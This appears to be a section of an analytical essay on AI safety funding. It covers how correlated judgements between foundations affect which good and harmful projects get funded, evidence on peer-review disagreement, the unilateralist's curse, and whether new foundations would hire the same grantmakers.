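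Let p be the chance that a funder accepts a project of a given quality. Let r be the correlation between two funders' decisions on projects of that quality, which is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Then

chance that both reject = (1 − p)² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint rejection rate if the two funders' decisions were unrelated, and the second is the increase that comes from thinking alike. With r at 0.8, both funders reject a good project 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 35 per cent of the time, so about 65 per cent of good projects get money. Both reject a bad project 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 77 per cent of the time, so about 23 per cent of bad projects get money.

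| Correlation r | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 23% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% |

The second funder adds p(1 − p)(1 − r) to the share of projects funded, so a higher correlation reduces the number of good projects rescued and the number of extra bad ones funded in the same proportion. A foundation that thought almost exactly like Coefficient Giving would do little good or harm as a second judge, but it would still have to assess all those applications. With r at 0.8, it would assess 25 applications for each good project it rescued, compared with five if r were 0.

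The correlation comes from one part of a funder's error. A funder's assessment of a project can be written as

assessment = true value + shared error + own error

Shared error is whatever both funders get wrong for the same reason, such as when both believe a certain line of research is hopeless. Own error is everything else, such as when one grantmaker misreads the budget, dislikes the founder on the phone, or gets a bad reference from someone with a grudge.

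A second funder with the same beliefs corrects the own error but can't do anything about the shared part. Suppose there are 100 good projects, and both foundations hold a mistaken belief that makes them refuse 25 of them, whoever reads the application. They each accept 80 per cent of the other 75 and lose the rest through carelessness and bad luck. One foundation then funds 60 projects. The second foundation makes its careless mistakes on different projects, so the two together fund 72. A third foundation of the same kind raises that to about 74. No number of them will ever fund more than 75, because the last 25 need a funder who doesn't hold the belief. (These two foundations have an r of exactly 0.5, so they match the second row of the table.)

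There is a related formula for several judges who pool their opinions. If n judges make errors of equal size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. It follows from the variance of an average. One judge's error has variance v, and the average of n such errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so the formula is just v divided by that. Ten funders with a correlation of 0.5 count for 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. A hundred of them would count for just under two. A field with ten equally large funders would have an effective number of funders of 10 by the measure of concentration, and could still contain fewer than two independent opinions.

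The two formulas use slightly different correlations. Funders' yes-or-no decisions are less correlated than the errors in their assessments, because two funders can judge a borderline project almost identically and still have one approve it and the other reject it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the decisions have a correlation of a bit under 0.6.

### How much trained assessors disagree

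The value of a second funder therefore depends on r. The best evidence about r comes from government research grants, where officials routinely ask several experts to judge the same application.

The best-known experiment concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most academic medical research in the United States. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the agency's review process with more than 40 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found essentially no agreement about which applications were better. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research in it. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but some gave much worse scores than others for the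 same number of weaknesses.

The reviewers then met in four mock panels, as they would at the NIH. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 among reviewers working alone. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance. Likewise, if a foundation's staff all agree after a meeting, they might be wrong to assume that another foundation's staff would have reached the same conclusion.

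The finding of zero agreement is limited because all 25 applications were strong enough to win funding eventually. Judges who can easily tell a good application from a terrible one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.37 and 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, it often fell close to zero.

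An estimate of zero agreement is therefore too low for the full range of applications, but agreement still seems weak there. In another experiment, 412 scientists judged 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected, and agreement was low again. The narrow range of applications is also less of a problem here, because a second funder matters most for projects near the bar, where applications resemble one another and assessors disagree most.

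*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much larger data set of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was 0.18 to 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged particular applications, which is hard to fix by training, and very little came from some reviewers being harsher overall than others.

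*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) reports similar reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from earlier studies, but also two studies with much higher agreement. One of these, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), looked at a European Union fellowship scheme and suggested that the high quality of the proposals might partly explain the agreement. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, the scores will be close together even when reviewers would rank the proposals quite differently.

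These statistics can't separate true quality from shared error, since both make reviewers' scores move together. But in the Norwegian data, the two combined explain less than a third of the variation in individual scores. Most of the rest is particular to one reviewer on one day, and a second funder can correct that kind of error even if it has the same beliefs as the first.

Coefficient Giving's staff, however, spend far longer on each case than a lone reviewer does, and several people read it. Averaging their judgements reduces individual errors but not shared ones, so two careful foundations will agree more than two hasty reviewers from the same pool. If single reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25, the averages of two separate groups of four will correlate at 0.57. A second foundation with the same beliefs therefore has fewer careless mistakes to catch, because the first is already a better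 judge.

Comparisons of whole review systems come closer to the case of two foundations. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) cites a comparison in which two similar systems ranked the same 248 proposals. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.29. Agreement was higher when Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council secretly gave 60 applications from early-career researchers to two separate panels. The panels agreed on funding 23 per cent and rejecting 60 per cent, and disagreed on the remaining 17 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.6.

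Some of this agreement arises only because both panels could recognise good work, and it must be removed before applying the formula for joint rejection. With the acceptance rates from the example, and half of the projects good, a kappa of 0.29 corresponds to an r of about 0.15, and a kappa of 0.6 to an r of about 0.5. A second funder would then raise the share of good projects funded from 60 per cent to between 72 and 80 per cent, and the share of bad ones from 20 per cent to between 28 and 34 per cent. This is a rough translation from medical research, but it suggests that even a second foundation with a very similar outlook would rescue a fair number of good projects.

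### Evidence from AI safety

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which two AI safety funders judged the same applications. The closest thing is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research ideas, which first required measuring how well people could. AI safety researchers scored short research proposals, and before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

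Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Overall agreement was 49 per cent, no better than before the discussions, though it reached 68 per cent when the researcher felt strongly confident afterwards. As with the NIH panels, talking to one colleague didn't bring people closer to the colleagues they hadn't talked to. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

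Agreement rose to 77 per cent on clear cases, where one researcher was confident about both proposals in a pair and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much grantmakers would disagree. An AI model wrote all 135 proposals, three for each research question, so the researchers were often choosing between ideas of similar quality. They also had no applicants to assess, whereas a grantmaker can look at a team's earlier work and call people who know the team. Two grantmakers who do this will often hear the same things. Even so, the researchers barely agreed on which ideas were good, which is striking because they work in the same small field and have similar training.

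### When the most optimistic funder decides

Disagreement between funders can rescue a good project that one of them missed, but it is dangerous when a project could do serious harm, because the project can go ahead if just one funder misjudges it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this danger in general terms. Several people can each take an action that would affect everybody. They all want what is best, but they estimate the action's value differently, and if each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but one was enough, and the rabbits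 went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

If each of N funders independently has a chance p of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Number of funders | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% |

The percentages for a single funder are made up. Nobody knows the real ones, which would also vary by project because people are more likely to miss subtle harm than obvious harm.

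A second funder adds less risk of harmful grants when its decisions are correlated with the first's. If each has a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent when they decide independently, but 7.4 per cent when their decisions have a correlation of 0.5. A donor who fears reckless grants would therefore prefer a second foundation that judges projects much as the first does, while a donor who wants fresh opinions would prefer one that judges them differently. But similarity only limits the risk the second funder adds and does not reduce the risk from the first. If the whole field shares a belief that makes a harmful project look good, the project is as likely to be funded with one funder as with fifteen.

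Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse. If fifteen funders all had to approve a good project, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 54 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. With two funders, moving from "either can fund" to "both must agree" therefore makes the decision depend on the more pessimistic funder instead of the more optimistic one.

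### What funders could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The simplest is to share information and arguments before anyone acts. They warn that this can be slow, that people may not know who else could act, and that well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing can also spread dangerous information. For example, a foundation that consults five others about a proposal to publish a hazardous technique reveals the technique to all five.

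Funders can also correct for the curse on their own, by asking what a project would be worth if everyone else had looked at it and thought it a bad idea. This means setting a higher bar. In the paper's worked example, where projects' true values and judges' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, one judge should act whenever a project looks better than nothing. Two judges should each wait until it looks at least 0.54 better, and four until it looks at least 1 better. They can do this without communicating, but each funder needs some idea of how many others could fund the project and has to be honest with itself about its own optimism.

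The remaining option is for funders to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an existing law or institution, or to a majority vote. In the paper's simulations with five judges, a majority vote came close to the result perfectly informed judges would get.

Lewars accepts that the unilateralist's curse is a serious objection to having more funders, especially in AI safety. He replies that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen large foundations, and that a handful of funders who compare notes are, in his view, hardly unilateralists. A lone funder can make harmful grants too, he argues, and nobody is in a position to talk it out of them. He adds that none of the remedies in the paper on the curse is to give the power to a single decision-maker.

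He is wrong about the last point. Bostrom and colleagues say explicitly that a group can avoid the curse by letting one member decide, and they give the example of a rule that only the tallest person may act. They don't recommend it, because the tallest person may have poor judgement and nobody would accept the rule. But in their simulations it did nearly as well as the more complicated method of raising everyone's threshold for acting. A single dominant funder would have the same advantage if nobody else could pay for the project.

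Lewars is right that fifteen is better than a hundred, but fifteen still isn't reassuring, because it raises the 5 per cent risk to 54 per cent.

His argument about comparing notes is stronger, but the remedy also needs the funders to agree beforehand to drop any risky project that either of them opposes. Without that agreement, one funder can go ahead with a project the other thinks dangerous, and the discussion will have achieved nothing. With it, a bad project gets money only when both funders misjudge it. If each wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad projects and their errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent get funded, compared with 5 per cent for a lone funder. Even if their errors are correlated with an r of 0.5, the figure is only 2.6 per cent. So two funders can be safer than one, provided that each is willing to give up a grant it believes in. Funders who compare notes on everything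 will also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second funder less useful.

The field also has more than one funder already. If ten independent funders each had a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful project, an eleventh would raise the chance that it gets funded from 40 to 43 per cent. A new foundation therefore changes little for a cheap project, because the most optimistic donor could probably pay for it already. It matters more for a $20 million project, which very few existing funders could support on their own.

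A more basic objection is that people who act alone have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have decided against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession, arguing that the historical record favours unilateralists. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also say that the curse can do good where something else already holds people back too much, and that more conformity would then make things worse.

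That may describe the controversial parts of AI safety that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024. Projects that are merely unpopular may need one enthusiastic funder who ignores everyone else, and the field may lack one.

### Grants that nobody can take back

The case for caution is much stronger for some grants than for others. If a foundation funds a useless research project or a badly run training course, it can stop after a year, and the field has lost some money and some people's time. Other funders can learn from the failure. It makes sense to let any funder make grants of this kind without asking the others.

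Some grants have effects that continue after the money stops. Once a researcher has published a method that makes AI systems more dangerous, no funder can withdraw it. An AI company that a grant helped to start may soon have its own investors and no longer need the foundation. A clumsy political campaign can tie AI safety to one party for years, and a badly drafted law may be very hard to repeal. In these cases the other funders can at most pay to limit the damage, which can turn into the kind of tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues warn about.

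For this second group, large funders could agree to require a yes from at least one other funder. The list of projects that need this second approval would have to be short. With the acceptance rates used earlier, moving from "either can fund" to "both must agree" cuts the share of bad projects funded from 36 to 4 per cent, but also cuts the share of good ones from 84 to 36 per cent. A long list would hurt political work most, since almost any campaign has effects that are hard to reverse, and applicants in this area already have the fewest funders to turn to.

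Funders would also have to decide who puts a project on the list. If this were left to the funder who likes the project, that funder would be the one most likely to think it harmless. But if any funder can add a project, a single pessimist can hold up whatever it dislikes, and a group that Coefficient Giving had refused might depend on Coefficient Giving again for its second chance. A vote among the large funders would avoid both problems but take some time.

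## Whether a second foundation would hire the same people

Whether two foundations make the same mistakes depends partly on who works for them. A second foundation would need grantmakers almost at once, and the easiest people to trust with the job are those who already do it at Coefficient Giving or Longview. The people it could realistically hire might therefore be mostly other funders' staff.

### How many grantmakers there are

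Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker there. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles.

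*AI safety funder bulletin* (August 2026) gives a larger total of 109 because it counts everyone who works on AI safety at each funder, including people who don't assess grants. Dividing each funder's expected 2026 giving by its staff shows which funders are most likely to be hiring.

| Funder | AI safety staff | Expected 2026 giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $14 million |
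| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $27 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $125 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | $10 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | $10 million |
| Manifund | 1 | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 | $4 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | no figure |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | no figure |

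If Hazell's 30 to 60 people handled all the money in the digest, each would have directed $9 million to $18 million in 2025 and would direct $30 million to $59 million in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had only three grant investigators in November 2025. They handled over $140 million that year, up from $40 million in 2024, when the team was about a third of the size. Its staff, judging their own grants, thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same, which suggests that the team had been short of people, not good projects. Longview Philanthropy went into 2026 with six AI grantmakers, and by November its team page listed ten people in its AI programme, including a chief of staff.

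More recent figures make the shortage look less rigid. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Staff time was still the main limit, but Coefficient Giving had changed how it used that time. It had simplified its process so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation, and gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to a new research organisation, Resolution.

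A grantmaker can therefore move much more money by making larger grants and checking each one less. If annual giving reached $5 billion, the field would need about 167 grantmakers if each moved $30 million a year, but only 50 if each moved $100 million. The number of grantmakers limits how many projects somebody can examine carefully, and small, unfamiliar projects probably suffer first.

### The argument under the hiring post

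In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was recruiting for more than ten roles in AI safety and biosecurity. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, made the case for applying in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. The hiring announcement gave a lower figure, an average of at least $10 million a year for each grantmaker.

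According to Muehlhauser, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the job often goes unfilled, and hiring rounds routinely close with fewer hires than planned. One commenter asked why the offer didn't go to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that too few applicants met the hiring bar, which Coefficient Giving kept high partly because managers' time was scarce too.

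He had extended the deadline for lack of applications. In June a rejected applicant posted what appeared to be Coefficient Giving's rejection email, which mentioned over 1,500 applications. That many people can apply without many of them being suitable, so the email doesn't prove that the shortage was imaginary, as the applicant claimed. But it does mean that the shortage depends on one organisation's hiring standard and on how many newcomers its managers can supervise. If 2 per cent of those applicants were good enough for a foundation with a slightly different standard, it could hire 30 people, as many as Hazell's lower estimate for the whole world.

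The blogger Scott Alexander recalled Hazell telling him that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work behind them. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that some roles need several years' experience but general grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university. He named four people on his own team who had started that way. Hazell then explained that he had meant only that senior people were much scarcer, not that all grantmakers must be senior. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer / Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, an advertisement for more senior posts, fits this account. It specifies at least three years of relevant experience for the lower level and generally five for the higher one.

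In September another commenter pointed out that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving doesn't require this. In January 2026 it hired Aidan Ewart, who had been an undergraduate at Bristol and a fellow at Anthropic. But if several foundations treat the same few universities as a sign of talent, they will compete for the same graduates.

Alexander compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on part-time recommenders, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two on the work, often without six years' experience in AI safety, and direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, or it doesn't and the fund is doing harm. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and couldn't see why they still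 needed money if Coefficient Giving had so much.

Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good one might still be short of money. It might be trying to diversify its funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. Its extra work might be useful, but not useful enough to fund. Or it might have found new ways to spend money soon after its last grant, or be waiting in a queue. He also thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund did a different job from his team. As far as he knew, nearly all its grants were made in response to applications, whereas most of his team's new staff time would go into working out what the field lacked and finding founders to build it. He suspected people with more time and context would have decided against some of the fund's grants.

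This answer explains why Coefficient Giving wants more staff, but it also suggests that only some skills are scarce. People who can choose sensibly among established organisations seem fairly easy to find, but those who can spot a gap, design an organisation to fill it and persuade someone to run it are much rarer. A second foundation that mainly wanted to make grantees less dependent on a single funder could start with the easier job and add its own money to the budgets of groups with a track record. It could also run open calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving closed one in AI governance to free staff for creating new organisations, and Hazell had seen promising proposals there wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them.

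Some commenters doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch guessed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 assessed grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 people. He thought a grantmaker could handle more than that, especially when many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that Abramovitch's count of workers was too low and that the ratio left out everyone who *could* work in the field with a grant. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and suggested that unspent money might be a reason for grantmakers to do the work themselves. Aaron Scher wanted much more evidence that creating new organisations succeeds before accepting that the field needed more people to do it.

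Their doubts matter for a second foundation because it might hire researchers, who would then stop doing research. If the new foundation mostly repeated assessments that Coefficient Giving would have made anyway, the field would lose their research and gain very little.

### When a grantmaker changes employer

Suppose a new foundation hires ten of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, each of whom gives away $30 million a year. The new foundation can give away $300 million a year, but Coefficient Giving gives away $300 million less until it replaces them. The field's total capacity hasn't grown, and it probably shrinks while people settle into their new jobs.

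If Coefficient Giving fills its ten empty posts with people from Longview, the vacancies only move to Longview. The field gains a grantmaker only when an organisation in this chain of hires recruits someone who isn't already a grantmaker. Muehlhauser says that a declined offer often leaves a post unfilled, which suggests that many of these chains would end with a vacancy.

Even so, the move would spread power. On the 2026 forecasts, shifting $300 million from Coefficient Giving to a new foundation raises the effective number of funders from 2.65 to about 4.1 without changing the total. A donor who cares mostly about grantees' dependence might think this well worth a few months of disruption, but the delay might matter more to someone who thinks the field has only a few years to prepare for very powerful AI.

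The ten grantmakers would still trust the same researchers and reject the same ideas, so they would bring much of their shared error with them. But they might fund some different projects, because they would have a different boss and donor. Hazell wrote that part of a grantmaker's job is to persuade senior people who lack the time to look into a project themselves, and that a donor's preferences sometimes rule out a grant the staff believe in. A grantmaker who left after losing several of these arguments could make those grants elsewhere.

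Outsiders on the staff would help only if they had the authority to approve grants. In the earlier example, Coefficient Giving's staff share a mistaken belief that makes them refuse 25 good projects out of 100. Suppose the new foundation hires eight people who hold that belief and two outsiders who don't. If it assigns applications at random, the outsiders receive about five of the 25 and approve four. If one of the other eight also has to agree, the foundation funds none. If it sends all 25 to the outsiders and lets them decide, it funds 20 with the same staff.

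### Who has moved so far

In the best-known move between funders, Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants to science and health, to become head of life sciences and curing diseases at the OpenAI Foundation. His move shows that a new foundation will hire senior people from Coefficient Giving, but neither his old job nor his new one is in AI safety.

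Hazell's own move is more relevant. He went from Coefficient Giving's AI governance team to the Astralis Foundation, a smaller and newer funder, where he now heads AI strategy. Before he became a grantmaker, he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more effectively, according to his Coefficient Giving profile. Astralis gained someone who knew the field well but whose idea of a good grant had formed largely at Coefficient Giving.

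People also move in other directions. Ben Goldhaber joined Coefficient Giving in April 2026 from the Future of Life Foundation, where he helped start new organisations. Ben Bateman, now chief of staff for its technical AI safety team, previously spent six years at GiveWell, where Coefficient Giving began. Ajeya Cotra, who led that team's programme in 2024, has left grantmaking and now works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

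Competition for staff is increasing, though these cases don't amount to a mass exodus. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* advertises for up to three people at any seniority, and Coefficient Giving was recruiting for US AI policy roles in Washington in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which has by far the most money per staff member in the table, is hiring for more than 20 roles, including a chief of staff for AI resilience. It is looking for grantmakers who want to back important work early and people from fields it "may not yet know" it needs.

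Becca Gong Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (2026) describes funders with AI wealth recruiting from nonprofits and global development organisations, at salaries those employers could never match. High pay adds someone to the field when it attracts a good manager from a health charity, though the charity loses that manager. If the new funders only hired grantmakers from one another, high pay would raise salaries without adding anyone.

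### Whether outsiders could do the job

Lewars accepts that new foundations may poach staff, and that they won't bring much new judgement if they all hire people with the same views. He replies that plenty of able people work outside effective altruism, the movement many AI safety funders came from. He points out that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs, and that some are already doing work that looks very cost-effective.

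The number is certainly large enough. Hiring 50 of them would roughly double the present supply of grantmakers and take only one in every 5,200. It is less clear how many could assess AI safety projects, and whether a foundation could find them.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* splits the work into three jobs: diagnosing what the field needs, designing a project to meet that need, and judging whether a particular person can carry it out. Most of the skills for the third job carry over from other fields. An aid manager who has run programmes in several countries has probably learned to read a budget, check references and notice when a confident director has no plan. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) likewise counts experience in venture capital, management or recruitment as good preparation.

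Diagnosis and design depend far more on knowledge of the field. A newcomer can tell that a research team is well organised, but may not know that two other groups have already tried its method and given up. 80,000 Hours warns about adverse selection, where a funder receives many proposals that others have rejected for good reasons. An inexperienced foundation with a lot of money would attract plenty of these. Even judging people can take knowledge of the field, since a grantmaker has to know what makes a researcher technically strong or a lobbyist credible to politicians.

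How much this matters depends on the subject. A former diplomat may be better than most AI safety specialists at assessing a project on international agreements, and a security engineer better at assessing one on protecting AI models from theft. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, thinks such expertise, if strong, can make up for a weaker background in AI safety, provided the person learns the basics. Research on how to train safe AI systems is harder for outsiders to judge. A foundation could pay technical experts to review those proposals, but most would come from the same small field and share its errors.

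Some of Coefficient Giving's hires support Lewars. Samantha Wright, who leads its grantmaking on strategic communications, used to fund climate communications at another foundation and before that spent over a decade running campaigns in film and social-impact media. Ed Williams came from the British civil service, where he worked on policy for AI data centres, and had been a management consultant. Neither came from an AI safety organisation, and both got jobs that drew on their earlier work.

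Most of the other recent hires with public profiles came from inside the field. Ryan Fugate had run operations at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Matt MacDermott had been a scientist at the AI safety lab LawZero. Erin Robertson had founded an AI safety charity and run an effective altruism group at university, and Rohan Subramani had led a research group on the safety of AI agents. Including Goldhaber and Ewart, six of nine people who joined between June 2025 and June 2026 came from the field. Nine people are too few to describe a staff of about 70, but one would expect this pattern when a job requires knowledge that few people outside the field have.

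Finding suitable outsiders also takes a lot of work. Suppose one in a thousand of the 260,000 aid workers, or 260 people, would make a good AI safety grantmaker. A very good test might pass 80 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else. About 2,800 people would pass, but only around 7 per cent of them would be suitable. A foundation in a hurry will be tempted to skip the search and hire someone a colleague already knows.

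Training could widen the pool of grantmakers, although Coefficient Giving's staff are doing some of it. MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering AI safety, has a grantmaking stream in which fellows help Coefficient Giving's grantmakers assess proposals and draft calls for new ones. A second foundation could hire these fellows, but they will have learned from Coefficient Giving what a good proposal looks like. A new foundation that wanted different judgement would have to train some of its own staff, or let people from other fields start with small budgets and give larger ones to those who did well.

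### How to measure the overlap

Funders could find out how far their talent pools overlap by comparing shortlists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same sum works for job candidates:

size of pool ≈ (finalists at A × finalists at B) / finalists at both

If Coefficient Giving had 40 finalists for its grantmaking jobs, Longview had 30, and 15 people were on both lists, the estimated candidate pool would be about 80 people. With only three people on both lists, the estimate would be about 400. The method assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to reach either shortlist. Well-known candidates will appear on both, which lowers the estimate, while candidates who apply to only one funder raise it. A recruiter trusted by both funders could compare the lists without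 showing either funder the other's candidates.

To show whether they hire from the same pool, funders would need to publish each grantmaker's previous two or three employers, any training under another funder's staff, and whether the person was hired through a personal contact. When a grantmaker leaves, it would also help to know how long the post stayed empty and whether the replacement came from another funder, an AI safety organisation or a different field. A few years of these records would show how often poaching eventually brings a new person into the field.

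Background is only a rough guide to what someone thinks, though. A former aid worker who has taken the standard courses may judge projects just as Coefficient Giving does, while two friends from the same Oxford college may disagree about most of them. To check whether newcomers judge differently, funders could ask them and experienced grantmakers to score the same 50 proposals separately. If the experienced grantmakers' scores correlated at 0.5 with one another but at only 0.2 with the newcomers' scores, the newcomers could be judging differently or making more random mistakes. To tell which, funders could have the newcomers score the proposals again some months later and compare the two sets of scores.

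## How hiring, recruitment targets and reputation could make foundations differ over time

A second foundation that opened with ten grantmakers from Coefficient Giving would share most of Coefficient Giving's opinions at first. Their opinions could diverge over time if the new foundation tested job candidates differently, recruited in different places, or gained a reputation that attracted different applicants for jobs or grants.

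### Why organisations fill up with similar people

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition theory to explain why an organisation's staff grow alike. People apply where they expect to fit in, managers hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees who don't fit leave. As an example, Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, says he thinks the merger of the carmakers Chrysler and Mercedes failed because they employed different kinds of people.

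The process can turn a small accident into a lasting difference. Suppose the new foundation's first two outside hires happen to be former diplomats. They tell other diplomats about vacancies, and they can recognise a good answer about treaty negotiations, so candidates who give one do better. A machine learning researcher who joins later finds few colleagues to talk to and leaves after a year. Ten years later, applicants know the foundation for its international work.

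The same process could also keep the two foundations alike. If all ten founding grantmakers came from Coefficient Giving, both they and their former colleagues there would tend to attract, hire and keep people like themselves. Schneider's theory explains how an early difference grows but not where it comes from. The founder is one likely source. Schein (1983) examined how founders shape an organisation's culture, and why companies still in their first generation tend to develop distinctive cultures.

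Evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues studied about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed by organisation. The data came from a single point in time, so they can't show whether each organisation's staff grew more alike. In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) used data from several points in time and found that selection did most to make people within an organisation similar, while attraction did most to make organisations differ.

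If that holds for foundations, changing who applies for jobs would make two foundations differ more than changing how they choose among applicants. But Oh and colleagues measured traits such as extraversion, and two equally extraverted grantmakers can still disagree about which AI research is worth funding.

The claim that misfits leave has the weakest support. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between how well employees' personalities matched and whether they left. But Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, describes a study of 939 executives at American banks in which those who differed most from the rest of their top team were more likely to leave. The study compared them on traits such as age, education and military service, not on their opinions. Even so, a small foundation should probably worry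 about departures, because if two of its ten grantmakers hold an unusual view and one resigns, it loses half of its internal disagreement.

### Coefficient Giving's hiring

A foundation can search widely and still hire people with one kind of judgement. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (February 2026), recruiting lead Phil Zealley explains that candidates who pass the initial review usually take a work test before any interview. The organisation pays them for their time, and staff grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.

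Paying candidates to take tests and grading the tests blind both bring in people from a wider range of backgrounds. A test can take five hours, and candidates can spare that time more easily if they are paid. Blind grading helps candidates without a famous university on their CV or a friend on the staff. Schneider reports a similar effect in the top five American orchestras, where women held about 5 per cent of places in 1970 and 25 per cent by 2000, after orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen. A study he cites found that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by half.

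Blind grading doesn't change what a grantmaker thinks is a good answer, though, just as the screen didn't change the judges' taste in music. Recruiters at Coefficient Giving design each test with hiring managers from the team the candidate would join. Zealley says the tests leave room for different answers, so that people can show creativity or strategic thinking. But if a test asks how to divide $10 million among four AI safety projects, and a candidate gives most of it to a line of research that the team considers hopeless, the grader may well see this as poor judgement. Now that AI models can write well, Coefficient Giving is redesigning its tests to rely more on judgement in complex situations. This increases the risk, because those are the situations where it is hardest to tell a bad answer from one the grader disagrees with.

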